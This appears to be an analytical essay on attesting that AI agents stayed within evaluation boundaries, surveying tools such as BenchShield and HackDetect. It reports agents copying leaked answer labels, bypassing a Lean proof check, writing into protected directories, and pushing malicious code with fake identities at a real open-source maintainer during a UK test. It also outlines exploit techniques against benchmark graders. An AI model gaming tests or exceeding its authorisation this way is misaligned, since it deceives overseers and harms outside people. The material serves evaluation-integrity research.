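# Evidence that an AI agent stayed within the boundary of an evaluation run

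## What an evaluation run is, and what its score leaves out

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and fetching web pages. Developers and outside testers measure agents with benchmarks, which are collections of tasks that each end in an automatic check, and report the share of attempts that pass. Readers take a higher share as a sign of a more capable agent. That inference holds only if the agent passed by doing the work, and the share doesn't show how it passed.

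In one task from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line work, an agent must group noisy billing records from a telecom business by customer. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of this task. In one, the agent built a matching pipeline from the supplied records and submitted the resulting clusters. In the other, the agent found the public repository that holds the task's source files, downloaded the answer labels that the tests use, and rearranged them into the required output format. The copied clusters passed all ten tests and earned a reward of 1.00, the same as the honest run.

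The pair comes from a September 2026 preprint that proposes a system for catching such cases. Two of its authors work at BenchFlow, the evaluation platform on which they built the system. Their collection of runs mixes exploits that arose on their own with ones that testers elicited, so the pair doesn't show how often agents copy. One example is still enough to show that copying and solving can produce the same score.

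The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found the same problem in its own logs. It sorts the cheating into solution contamination, where a model obtains information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. The copied clusters are solution contamination. CAISI also found cheating that didn't involve leaked answers, such as models crashing servers with crude denial-of-service attacks on tasks that called for exploiting a particular vulnerability.

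### One run, from setup to record

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the setup of the environment to the recording of the score. The harness is the software that sets up the environment, passes the agent's actions to it and collects the result. Terminal-Bench 3 uses a harness called Harbor, which the same team built. Usage varies. Harbor and Anthropic both call a run a trial. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research and development, uses "harness" to mean only the program that executes the model's tool calls and submits its patches, which makes it part of the agent.

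Harbor's *Overview* describes a task as a directory with a written instruction, an environment specification and a test script. To set up a run, Harbor first builds the environment as a container, an isolated set of files and processes on a host machine. This container is the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent acts. For the record-matching task, it contains the billing records as CSV files. The correct grouping is in two label files that belong to the tests.

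The agent then reads its task, issues a command, reads the output and issues another, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The transcript records what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what replies it received. Terminal-Bench 3 leaves the internet open during this phase so that agents have their full set of tools. It instructs them not to look up solutions or hints for the task, and Terminal-Bench calls this instruction "surprisingly effective". But an agent that ignores the instruction can still reach a published copy of the labels.

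When the agent finishes, its work passes to the outcome procedure, which decides whether the run passed. This procedure may be a test script, a scoring program or a model acting as judge. The handoff is the declared point where the work passes over. Terminal-Bench 3 keeps the agent and the outcome procedure in separate containers. The harness downloads the files that the task names as deliverables, logs them and uploads them to the second container, an arrangement that Harbor (2026) introduced in May. The outcome procedure receives only copies of those files from the agent's sandbox, so it has no access to running processes or leftover scripts. In the record-matching task, the only file transferred is a list of customer clusters.

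The test script runs on that file and writes the run's score, a number, to a reward file. Afterwards the harness keeps a directory for the run. According to Harbor's *Artifact Collection*, this directory holds the collected files, material from the agent and from the tests, the configuration and the result. A manifest lists each collected file, where it came from and whether the copy succeeded. Harbor does not fail the run if a copy fails.

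Zheng and colleagues count one more stage, release, in which logs, rewards and feedback leave the run. Some of this material may be visible to the agent in a later run. An agent that can read the previous run's test output has an advantage that the task's author may not have planned for.

### Where the difference between the two runs disappears

After scoring, only the rewards go forward into the headline figure. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether packaged instructions called skills help agents, follows Terminal-Bench in its arithmetic and writes it out. With $r_{t,i}$ as the reward for attempt $i$ at task $t$, a number between 0 and 1, three attempts at each of 87 tasks give

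$$s_t = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} r_{t,i}, \qquad \text{PassRate} = \frac{1}{87}\sum_{t=1}^{87} s_t .$$

A single run affects the pass rate only through its reward $r$, and can move it by at most 1/261, or about 0.4 percentage points. If a copying run replaces an honest one with the same reward, the pass rate doesn't change, so no later analysis of the pass rate can tell the two apart.

Scores of zero lose information in the same way. In *FrontierCS 2*, the model's provider refused two runs of Gemini 4 Argon before the agent made a final submission, and the benchmark counts both as failures. The rule is defensible and the benchmark discloses it, but the pass rate doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

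Publishing every reward separately would not distinguish the two record-matching runs, because their rewards are equal too. The difference is lost earlier, when the outcome procedure receives a file of clusters with no record of how they were derived. An excellent honest solution would look just as good as copied answers, so a stricter comparison with the labels would only favour the copy. The evidence that separates the runs is in what the agent did before it wrote the file. Benchmarks often keep some of that evidence. *SkillsBench*, for example, requires complete trajectory metadata before it selects a run for the average, but the formula for the average does not use that metadata.

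When agents' scores are close, a few copied passes can change which one ranks higher. At the first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.4% and Fable 5 passed 33.8%. Terminal-Bench plots 272 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 265 for Fable 5, so if each run weighs the same, two copied passes would account for the whole gap. This calculation is not evidence that either model copied, and the published percentages could not show whether one did.

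There is experimental evidence that a reachable answer can distort a comparison between models. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, gave three open models multi-step questions about Wikipedia passages under matched conditions. The baseline contained only the information that the benchmark allows. A second condition added a source with the correct answer, and a third added a source of the same form with a wrong answer of the same type. Accuracy was 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer planted than with the wrong one, depending on the model, so the scores depended on the planted value. At baseline, the larger of two Qwen2.5 models led the smaller by 5.0 points. With the correct answer available, that lead disappeared and the larger model scored 0.6 points lower, a difference too uncertain to count as a reversal.

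The models are small and, by 2026 standards, old, and the researchers planted the answers themselves, so the figures do not estimate how much copying inflates real leaderboards. More importantly here, Luo and Peng state that their comparisons identify average effects over a set of questions, not the cause of success in any particular run. Even knowing exactly how much a leak inflates a benchmark would therefore not be enough to tell which of the two record-matching runs was legitimate.

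### A claim about one run

Separating them requires a statement about the run itself. A boundary attestation is a checkable statement, with supporting evidence, that one named run stayed within its declared boundary. The evaluation boundary is the set of limits on what the agent may see, change, reach and hand over during the run. It covers the path to the score, where the hidden labels are, and the outside world, including any server the agent should not touch. Zheng and colleagues aim for something similar for the path to the score, and call it an evidence-backed run-level claim.

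An attestation is separate from a good score. The copying run passed its tests but could not honestly receive an attestation, while an agent that worked only from the billing records and produced poor clusters would fail the tests but could receive one. This is why Zheng and colleagues report the task outcome (pass, fail or error) separately from their verdict on the run's integrity. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, make the same distinction within the benchmark between scoring, which assigns credit, and verification, which supplies evidence that the agent earned that credit in a way that fits the claim about its ability.

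A certificate that the sandbox is secure describes the equipment, not the agent's conduct, and somebody could issue it before any agent had started work. In the copying run, the separate container kept the agent away from the tests, and the agent's file arrived through the only authorised handoff. But the labels leaked from a public website, which hardening the test container could not have prevented. In the honest run, the agent attempted the same leaky task and did not take the leaked labels. A flaw in a task is therefore a good reason to repair the task, but it doesn't show that every agent that attempted it exploited the flaw. A clean inspection doesn't prove that they all stayed within the boundary either, because an inspector can only rule out the routes that he or she thought to examine.

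An attestation covers one run, under one boundary and with one set of tools, so it doesn't show that the model behaves well in general. Anthropic recommends several trials per task because a model's output varies between trials, and there is no reason to think its choice between solving a task and copying a solution stays fixed. The agent in a clean run may have respected the rules, or it may never have come across the repository, and the attestation would be the same in both cases. Predicting the model's future behavior requires many runs and an argument about how future conditions compare with the tested ones.

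The remaining claim, "this run stayed within its boundary," is narrower than any of these, but it still depends on the answers to six separate questions. A confident answer to one of them does little to answer the others.

Terminal-Bench 3 allows agents to use the web but tells them not to look up solutions. That rule presumably permits searching for general methods of matching names and forbids consulting the task's own repository, but someone has to define the boundary, preferably before the run. Zheng and colleagues record it in a file they call a task binding.

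The next question is what happened during the run. For the copying run, finding the download is enough. For the honest run, a reader would want to know what else the agent opened or contacted besides the CSV files, and which record would show it. The reader would also want to know whether that record is genuine. The agent has a command line inside the sandbox throughout the run, and some of the logs may originate there, so it matters who could have written or altered each log.

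The case for the honest run depends on showing that the agent never fetched the labels. A log with no download in it is equally consistent with a run in which none took place and one in which the logging missed a download, so the case also depends on whether the log is complete.

Even if all of that holds, the result may not reflect what the task's author wanted to see, which was records matched by inference. Shao and colleagues point out that ordinary searching, caching or file access can comply with every stated rule and still spoil the measurement, so a run could remain inside its boundary without the author learning anything about the agent's skill.

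Finally, an outsider should be able to check the attestation, because whoever signs it may be mistaken or have an interest in the score. Repeating the check requires the same evidence and the same task. Shaw (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, lists the record-matching task as telecom-entity-resolution, marks the whole collection as alpha, and warns that its maintainers will keep adding, removing and revising tasks. An attestation that names the task without its version may soon refer to a different set of files.

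## What counts as the evaluation boundary

People use "boundary" for two limits on an agent. One protects the process that produces the score. The other, containment, limits which outside systems and people the agent may affect while it works. An agent can break either limit without breaking the other.

Zheng and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program, the kernel, checks each proof. The agent edited the proof source to switch on a debugging option that skips the kernel's check, and supplied an invalid term as the proof. The scoring procedure ran in a separate container, applied the agent's patch as the task prescribed, rebuilt the project from scratch and awarded 1.00. The score was therefore not evidence that the agent had proved the theorem, but nothing in the account suggests that the agent affected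 anyone outside the sandbox.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite case in July 2026, when it set agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an account of later analyses by AISI and Anthropic, adds that the agent kept trying until it reached its limit on tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and the run ended. The attack gained the agent nothing, so a score of zero for the run would be accurate but would not record the attempt to deceive the maintainer.

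The two limits also need different protection. Cutting off the internet would not have stopped the Lean exploit, which arrived inside a permitted file, and running the tests in a separate container would not have protected the maintainer.

### Seven conditions on the path to the score

Zheng and colleagues propose BenchShield, a system that covers the path to the score. They assume that every run goes through the same six stages: setup or reset, the agent's work, handoff, outcome computation, reward collection and release. To identify what could go wrong, they collected failures and attacks from earlier research and traced each one from its source to the score. They grouped failures together only if they broke the same condition and called for the same evidence and the same repair. This produced seven "integrity dimensions", numbered I1 to I7.

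| Dimension | What has to hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| I1, observation | Protected material stays hidden from the agent | The agent opens the file of correct answers |
| I2, authority | The agent does not control anything that belongs to the outcome procedure | The agent edits the test script so that every test passes |
| I3, handoff | The agent's work reaches the outcome procedure only as declared deliverables | The tests load a helper file that the agent left behind and the task never declared |
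| I4, source of the reward | The score comes from the outcome procedure's own output | The harness reads the score from a file that the agent can write |
| I5, failure handling | Crashes, timeouts, malformed output and skipped tests do not count as a pass | The tests crash on a malformed answer and the harness records a pass |
| I6, release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers do not give away protected material or carry over into later runs | A new run starts with the previous run's test log still on disk |
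| I7, semantic adequacy | An accepted result means what the task intended | The agent submits correct clusters that it copied |

Meeting one condition does little to ensure that the others are met. The tests can stay secret even if the agent can overwrite the program that runs them, and a trustworthy reward collector can accurately report a score that the outcome procedure should not have given. I5 can be breached without misconduct, for example when an honest agent's malformed file crashes the tests and the agent is credited with a pass.

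A single exploit often involves several dimensions. In the Lean run, the agent took control of one of the proof checker's settings (I2), delivered it through the declared patch (I3), and obtained a pass that no longer showed that a proof existed (I7). In Zheng and colleagues' collection, the most common step between dimensions was from I2 to I4, with 24 instances. In these, agents gained control of something the evaluation trusted, which then became the source of the reward.

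To compare a run with these conditions, BenchShield translates the run's records into seven types of event:

- Expose(*r*, *a*): resource *r* becomes visible to actor *a* (I1).
- Mutate(*r*, *a*): actor *a* changes or controls resource *r* (I2).
- Handoff(*h*): declared object *h* passes to the outcome procedure (I3).
- Verify(*I*, *v*): outcome procedure *v* runs on the set of inputs *I* (I3 and I5).
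- Reward(*s*, *x*): the harness reads score or status *x* from source *s* (I4).
- Release(*r*, *a*): resource *r* goes out to actor *a* (I6).
- SemanticWitness(*r*, *ℓ*, *e*): an auditor attaches label *ℓ* to resource *r* on the strength of evidence *e* (I7).

Whether access is allowed depends on both the actor and the file. The outcome procedure is supposed to read the answer labels, but Expose(labels, agent) breaks I1. The first six event types record structural facts, and each updates BenchShield's account of the run's state. The seventh records an interpretation, which can count against the agent in the final verdict but cannot erase or rewrite the structural events.

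### What the formal model establishes

Zheng and colleagues wrote the stages and the first six conditions in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. They checked the description with TLC, a program that explores the states those steps can reach. The model is small enough to search exhaustively. It tracks the current stage and facts such as which resources the agent has seen or changed, which objects it has submitted and where the reward came from, but not individual system calls or network packets.

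TLC tests three things. The first is safety. If $\mathrm{Reach}(C)$ is the set of states that a safe configuration $C$ can reach, and $I_k(q)$ means that condition $k$ holds in state $q$, the requirement is

$$\forall q \in \mathrm{Reach}(C):\quad I_1(q) \wedge I_2(q) \wedge \dots \wedge I_6(q).$$

A model in which no agent could submit anything would never reach a bad state, but it would be useless. So TLC also has to find at least one path by which an honest agent can complete the task, a requirement called non-vacuity. Finally, the researchers switch on known weaknesses one at a time, and TLC should find a counterexample for each, which is a sequence of steps that ends in a bad state. If letting the agent write to trusted files produced no counterexample, the rule against it would not be preventing any bad states.

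Passing all three checks shows that the rules are consistent with each other, exclude the attacks they describe, and allow honest work. Zheng and colleagues note that the checks validate only the model, and that separate evidence has to show that a real container's permissions, network controls and file transfers match it.

Zheng and colleagues describe a *SkillsBench* task based on the game Civilization VI in which the agent ran as an ordinary user and the administrator account owned the graded output directory. The agent discovered that the sandbox provider's control service accepted commands from inside the container without a password, and used it to write an answer into the protected directory. No rule in the model was wrong, and the task's author could not have found the vulnerability by rereading the task, because the service belonged to the harness and appeared in none of the task's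 files. The outcome procedure later rejected the file and the reward was 0.0. Zheng and colleagues still classify the run as a violation because their definition includes attempts.

The model is also coarse in places. It treats a declared deliverable as one indivisible object, so TLC cannot detect harmful code inside a file that the agent was supposed to hand over. The proof does not cover I7. The model can record that a question about meaning is open, but it has no structural rule for settling it.

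### The binding for the record-matching task

The six stages and seven dimensions are the same for every task, and the task binding connects them to particular files and addresses. For the telecom record-matching task, it puts the billing records on the agent's side of the boundary and reserves the two label files for the outcome procedure. It declares one handoff, the file of customer clusters, and classifies that file as data.

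The binding's network entry allows network access but forbids the JSON files in the test folder of the task's public repository, because they are a published copy of the labels. A complete block would have been easier to enforce, but it would have removed tools that agents are meant to have in Terminal-Bench 3. The binding ends with an open question for review about whether the agent inferred the clusters from the records or copied them from published labels.

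BenchShield inspects the task's files and the harness configuration, lists what it finds, and produces a template. The author then fills in what depends on the task's purpose, such as which files are deliverables. The author cannot use the binding to switch off a general rule, and if they leave out a resource that the software has found, the evidence will have a visible gap. If a task deliberately shows agents something that contains answers, the author can authorise that channel in a separate file.

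The forbidden address would not match a copy of the repository under another name, even though the copy would hold the same labels. The review question would still apply, because it covers published labels wherever they are, but answering it takes judgement, whereas a program can match an address. Zheng and colleagues present this binding alongside the exploit it forbids, so it is good evidence that an author can express the rule but no evidence that an author would have thought of it before seeing an agent download the labels.

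This may explain why they describe the copying run in two ways. They trace the exploit to I1, because the agent saw protected labels, but they also write that it breached no structural boundary and that only a judgement about the downloaded files reveals the shortcut. Both descriptions make sense in light of the declaration. If the binding lists the published copy, the download matches a forbidden entry. Otherwise, the download is ordinary web traffic until somebody recognises the answers in the files.

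The binding does not cover containment. An agent could solve the record-matching task honestly and also vandalise the public repository. No evaluator would accept that run, but it could satisfy all of the first six conditions, because none of them concerns damage to a third party. An attestation that covers both limits therefore also needs a declaration of which effects the agent may have on the outside world.

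### Why the declaration has to come first

The main reason to fix the boundary before the run is that once people know the score, they have a motive to draw the boundary where it suits them. If a model passes by an odd route, its developer has reason to call the route resourceful and a competitor has reason to call it cheating. Without a written rule, there is no neutral way to settle the argument. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), which tests a gate that admits or blocks an agent's proposed actions, similarly fixes each test case's trusted state, sources open to tampering and expected outcome before scoring any model output.

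The reason is also practical, because the harness can record or block only what its designers configured it to monitor. BenchShield can apply a revised checker to the sealed records of an old run without rerunning the agent, so a mistake in the rules can be corrected later. However, a revised checker cannot recover a network log that nobody kept. A verdict under revised rules is a new claim and should be reported with the version of the boundary it uses.

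A boundary declared early may still not be sensible. Zheng and colleagues require every binding to leave at least one honest route to a solution, and they test this with actual runs. In AISI's exercise, which lacked such a test, some prompts wrongly placed the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with such instructions, the model tried to attack the prohibited route anyway. Those runs were pursuing the solution the designers intended but crossed the boundary as written, so an attestation based on those instructions would have favored agents that gave up.

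### Connected, but not authorised

AISI's runs are a useful test of the definition because the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access, so that they could download tools. It also disabled the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in total, and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

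AISI says explicitly that no agent escaped its sandbox. The agents used an internet connection that they were supposed to have. This differs from the other runs described in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), in which a prompt wrongly told models that they had no internet access. If the boundary were defined by which machines an agent can reach, none of the 19 actions would have crossed it.

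They exceeded their authorisation. An agent that downloads a tool from GitHub and an agent that submits malicious code to a stranger's GitHub project both connect to the same site, so a list of permitted addresses would allow both or block both. To distinguish them, the declaration has to cover what the agent may do at an address. For instance, it may fetch public files but not open accounts, publish anything or write to people.

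AISI had made no such declaration to the agents. It acknowledges that it did not specifically instruct them to avoid social engineering or exploiting the open internet, because this had not seemed clearly necessary with earlier models. The count of 19 therefore rests on a standard that the institute applied afterwards. Few people would dispute the result for fake identities and malicious code, but other cases are less clear. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with several internet services and used them to make its attack tools reachable from outside. A human security tester might do much the same with permission, but AISI had not specified whether the agent had permission. AISI reviewed all the runs with automated scans and expert reading and found no unsanctioned action in the other 112. This is reassuring, but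 it is weaker than a finding that those runs stayed within a declared limit.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, was most surprised that AISI had not restricted the network at all. Given the unrestricted network and the disabled filters, he found the attacks unsurprising. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute makes a related objection, quoted in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." On this view, talk of agents going rogue hides the decisions of the people who set up the test.

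Those decisions clearly mattered, and AISI accepts that its design partly enabled the behaviour, but they don't fully explain it. Some agents acted this way even when their instructions allowed the intended solution, and models differed under similar conditions. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic restarted models from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Those three may look safer than they are, since AISI could not rule out that newer models held back because they recognised a test. The dispute over blame is secondary for an attestation, which has to establish whether the agent acted outside its permission, however well or badly the test was designed.

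A written prohibition would not have been enough to prevent the attack either. In follow-up experiments, AISI edited the summary of events it gave Mythos 5 to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Reviewers can judge a run against a declared boundary, but keeping the agent inside it requires network controls and live monitoring. In July, AISI had not tailored either of these to the exercise, and it discovered the activity only because its general security monitoring detected traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), an update from 1 October, reports that the institute has since introduced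 tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring.

The incident shows how a containment breach can also affect the path to the score. An agent broke containment by leaving public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. Wiping the sandbox between runs would not have prevented this, because the leftovers were on a third party's website. I6 exists to prevent this kind of carry-over. Because of the carry-over, the 10 affected runs were not independent trials, so it would be a mistake to read 10 out of 122 as a stable rate of misconduct.

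### Tasks that nobody can fully list

Nobody could have been expected to write the rule "do not create a second account to vouch for the code you submitted from the first" in advance. More open tasks allow more such acts, which makes it less plausible that a declaration could name them all. Zheng and colleagues concede part of this, saying that their fixed lifecycle may need extending or adapting for evaluations such as multi-turn negotiation or open-ended exploration.

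A list of only the permitted routes can exclude legitimate solutions that its author did not foresee. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 10.7% of them, the automatic check had rejected an acceptable result. Those errors concern outcomes, not boundaries, but a narrow list of approved methods would lead to similar errors and also accuse honest agents of cheating. Dong and colleagues also point out that a benchmark with its own closed websites can restrict agents to approved addresses, but that on the live web, looking things up is part of the skill being tested.

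The usual reply is that a boundary can specify what happens to cases it doesn't cover, so it doesn't have to settle every case beforehand. If BenchShield cannot classify an event that could affect the reward, it stops and returns the verdict "Inconclusive". It attaches other uncertain matters to the run as open questions. A route therefore shouldn't pass just because no one thought to forbid it.

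I think this reply works for the path to the score, but each case sent for review restores some of the discretion that an advance declaration was supposed to remove, since the reviewer decides after the agent has acted. This is less of a problem if the author fixes the question beforehand, as the record-matching binding does, and if the reviewer doesn't know the score. BenchShield does part of this, since the auditor that examines a deliverable does not see the reward.

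The reply needs changing for containment, because BenchShield's rule applies only to unknown events that bear on the reward, and an email to a stranger may not. But effects on the outside world are easier to limit by category than sources of information are. An author can't list every web page that might contain an answer, but can allow an agent to read pages and install software, and require approval for anything that publishes, sends a message, opens an account or changes a system outside the sandbox. That rule would have covered the second GitHub account without anyone having to anticipate it. For tasks that require agents to send messages or publish things, the author would have to name the permitted recipients and sites, or supply simulated ones.

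## A weakness in the test and its use in a particular run

Reports of cheating on benchmarks often conflate four facts about a forbidden route, although evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. The route may exist in the task or its infrastructure (exposure). The agent may try to take it (attempt). The agent may get the file, permission or control it was trying to get (success). The score may change as a result (effect).

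In the telecom record-matching task, both agents could access the same published labels, but only one took them. In the Lean run, the agent found an exploit that worked. It also tried to edit a stored build cache but gave up, and the edit was never part of the patch it submitted. The Civilization agent got its file into the protected directory but earned no reward.

An agent can try to exploit a test that has no real weakness. Zheng and colleagues split the cheating in their collection into 419 exploit episodes, each following one route, and had annotators name the condition that made each episode possible. The annotators found no fitting category for 43% of the episodes. Roughly half of their notes on these episodes describe an agent relying on some property of its workspace that the outcome procedure ignored. A score can also be wrong without any such attempt. Shao and colleagues found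 that WildClawBench, a benchmark of long real-world tasks, gave full credit to an empty submission.

### Exposure, engagement and mislead

Shao and colleagues arrange these facts in a chain that they call Expose, Exploit, Mislead. Their tool, HackDetect, gives a language model the records of a finished run, and the model fills in three main labels. The exposure label names the weakness, such as a readable file of hidden answers. The engagement label describes how the agent dealt with it:

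- *None*: the agent didn't use the weakness, or the error arose entirely in the scoring.
- *Passive*: revealing information reached the agent without a deliberate search and influenced the result.
- *Active*: the agent deliberately read, searched for or otherwise used the shortcut.
- *Engineered*: the agent built something to exploit the weakness, such as a program that tried about 200,000 random seeds until it could predict the test environment.

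The mislead label is "no", "partial" or "yes", depending on whether the score overstates the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. "Partial" is for tasks with several scored dimensions where the agent gamed only some of them.

Engagement and mislead vary independently. An agent that deliberately opens a hidden file but doesn't use it gets "active" for engagement and "no" for mislead, while the empty WildClawBench submission gets "none" and "yes".

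HackDetect has no label for an agent that tried to open the hidden answers and was refused. BenchShield records such an attempt, but its verdicts don't grade how deliberate the agent was. The tools differ because Shao and colleagues designed HackDetect to check whether a score is a sound measurement, which a refused attempt hardly affects, while Zheng and colleagues designed BenchShield to check whether the agent kept to the boundary.

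Shao and colleagues measure the size of the effect, where they can, as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score obtained through the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. For the empty submission this was easy: rescoring it with a check for valid work gave $G = 1.00$. On Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the remaining runs 0.403, a gap of 0.447. That gap compares groups of runs. For one copying run, $S_{\text{intended}}$ is a score that nobody observed, and the agent might have solved the problem honestly if the paper had been out of reach. HackDetect therefore uses a more modest test for its mislead label, in which the grader's record has to show that the affected part of the submission received credit.

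### BenchShield's four verdicts

Alongside the task outcome, BenchShield reports one of four verdicts on each run.

| Verdict | When BenchShield returns it | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | The task binding, the recorded events and the required evidence satisfy every check that applies | The result did not come through any forbidden route that the model covers. Whether it shows the intended skill is a separate judgement |
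| VectorExposed | Analysis of the task found a possible forbidden route, and there is no evidence that the agent took it | The task needs repair. There is no finding against the agent |
| AgentViolation | Infrastructure evidence shows that the agent attempted or used a forbidden route | The agent crossed the boundary or tried to. The score may or may not have changed |
| Inconclusive | Evidence is missing or contradictory, the binding is invalid, the run used an unsupported mode, or an event that could affect the reward is unrecognised | Nothing about the agent's conduct or the task |

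An honest run on a flawed task can't receive a verdict better than VectorExposed, so the agent loses the clean verdict, Checked, because of the task author's mistake. VectorExposed is also only as reliable as the run's records, because a poorly logged run would show no evidence of use even if the agent had exploited the flaw.

None of the four verdicts means that the score is wrong but the agent is blameless. Zheng and colleagues write that an honest agent on a malformed task receives Inconclusive, which gives a reader less information than HackDetect's "none" and "yes". Their pseudocode also returns Inconclusive as soon as a run enters a forbidden state. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of AgentViolation, and anyone who rebuilt the system would have to choose between the pseudocode and the definition.

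### Whether a failed attempt should count

Some benchmarks, such as BenchShield, count failed attempts and others do not, and this choice can greatly change the reported rate of misconduct. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran agents 1,300 times on 20 software projects that would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. With the help of a language model, they gave every run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. In 13.8% of runs the agent took at least one step that looked like an exploit (a score of 0.3 or more), and in 10.2% it put a deliberate bypass into the work it submitted (0.85 or more). None of the runs with a bypass earned a reward, so the misconduct rate is 13.8%, 10.2% or zero, depending on whether one counts attempts, submitted bypasses or rewarded ones. All three figures could be too low, since the audit can only catch exploits that leave a trace.

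The argument for counting attempts is that when one fails, the defences usually stopped it, not the agent. Desai and colleagues report that their defences caught all 132 submitted bypasses. If only rewarded exploits counted, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 would both have clean records, although GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. On a benchmark with weaker tests, that difference could affect the scores. The argument is even stronger for containment, because in AISI's exercise the agent had attacked a stranger even though the open-source maintainer refused the malicious code.

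A failed attempt may leave the measurement intact. If an agent starts on an exploit, drops it and then solves the task properly, its pass is still evidence of skill, and discarding the run loses that evidence. Attempts are also harder to recognise than effects. Desai and colleagues' lower threshold counts any probing of the outcome procedure, which an engineer might do in good faith to find out why a submission failed. An agent that gets a "permission denied" message may have been looking for the answers or just exploring.

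*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard. It counts a pass as a violation only if the transcript shows a mechanism for cheating, the intent to use it, and relevance to the grade. If an undeserved pass doesn't meet all three conditions, the paper calls it "unearned" instead. For example, one agent received credit even though it wrote the required tests in a new file instead of the existing file that the rubric named.

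Luo and colleagues audit only runs that passed, so they miss any violations in runs that failed. In their comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 49 tasks, 36 of them with violations. Its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 36 tasks, 4 of them with violations. Of the 13 passes that disappeared, 12 were on tasks where Fable 5 had cheated. Fable 5.1 may have failed those tasks without trying the shortcuts, or it may have tried them and still failed, and an audit of passing runs can't show which.

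For a boundary attestation, BenchShield's rule seems better. An agent whose attempt to leave was blocked did stay inside, but only because of the sandbox, and the reader of an attestation wants to know how the agent behaved. A reader who only needs to know whether the score is sound can accept a run with a failed attempt. The label AgentViolation alone doesn't show that reader whether the attempt succeeded or earned credit, so a report should include both facts.

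### What an audit can find before a run

Exposure is the only one of the four facts that can be investigated before an agent starts work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool for doing this. BenchJack directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark runs and where its scoring code handles anything the tested agent controls. The coding agent scans for eight classes of flaw, including answers shipped with the test and scoring code that executes whatever the tested agent submits. It then writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, so the resulting score demonstrates the flaw.

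BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. On SWE-bench Verified, the exploit was a nine-line configuration file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every test result to a pass. Wang and colleagues set BenchJack the goal of scoring as high as possible without doing the work, so its results show that an agent could exploit these benchmarks but are not evidence that the agents on a leaderboard did.

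Researchers can also plant the weaknesses themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds known weaknesses to 89 tasks and monitors that record when an agent exploits one. This makes it easy to establish that an agent used a planted weakness, but an agent that cheats in some other way is recorded as not hacking.

BenchShield's check before a run uses taint analysis, a technique from software security that marks untrusted or secret material and follows the mark wherever the material can flow. It has four steps:

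1. The software builds a graph from the task's files and the harness configuration. The nodes are resources and components, such as files and programs, and the links are operations such as reading, writing and handing over.
2. It marks the starting points of four kinds of influence: agent control, protected information, failures, and stale material from earlier runs.
3. It spreads each mark along the links and keeps track of the stage of the run and the boundaries the mark has passed.
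4. It reports a path whenever a mark arrives somewhere it shouldn't, for instance when protected information reaches the agent (I1) or agent control reaches the outcome procedure's own files (I2).

In the Lean task, the mark for agent control passes into the agent's submitted patch and then into the rebuild that produces the result. The patch is a permitted handoff, but it keeps the mark because it contains code that will run. BenchShield reports breaches of I2 and I3, but not of I4, because the trusted procedure still produces the score. The finding also indicates that the right repair is to restrict what a patch may contain rather than lock the test files.

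Some facts can't be determined from the code's syntax, such as whether a setup file contains an answer. Language models inspect the package for these facts, and they may add marks and links but not delete any. The analysis deliberately errs towards reporting routes that might exist.

### The comparison with BenchJack

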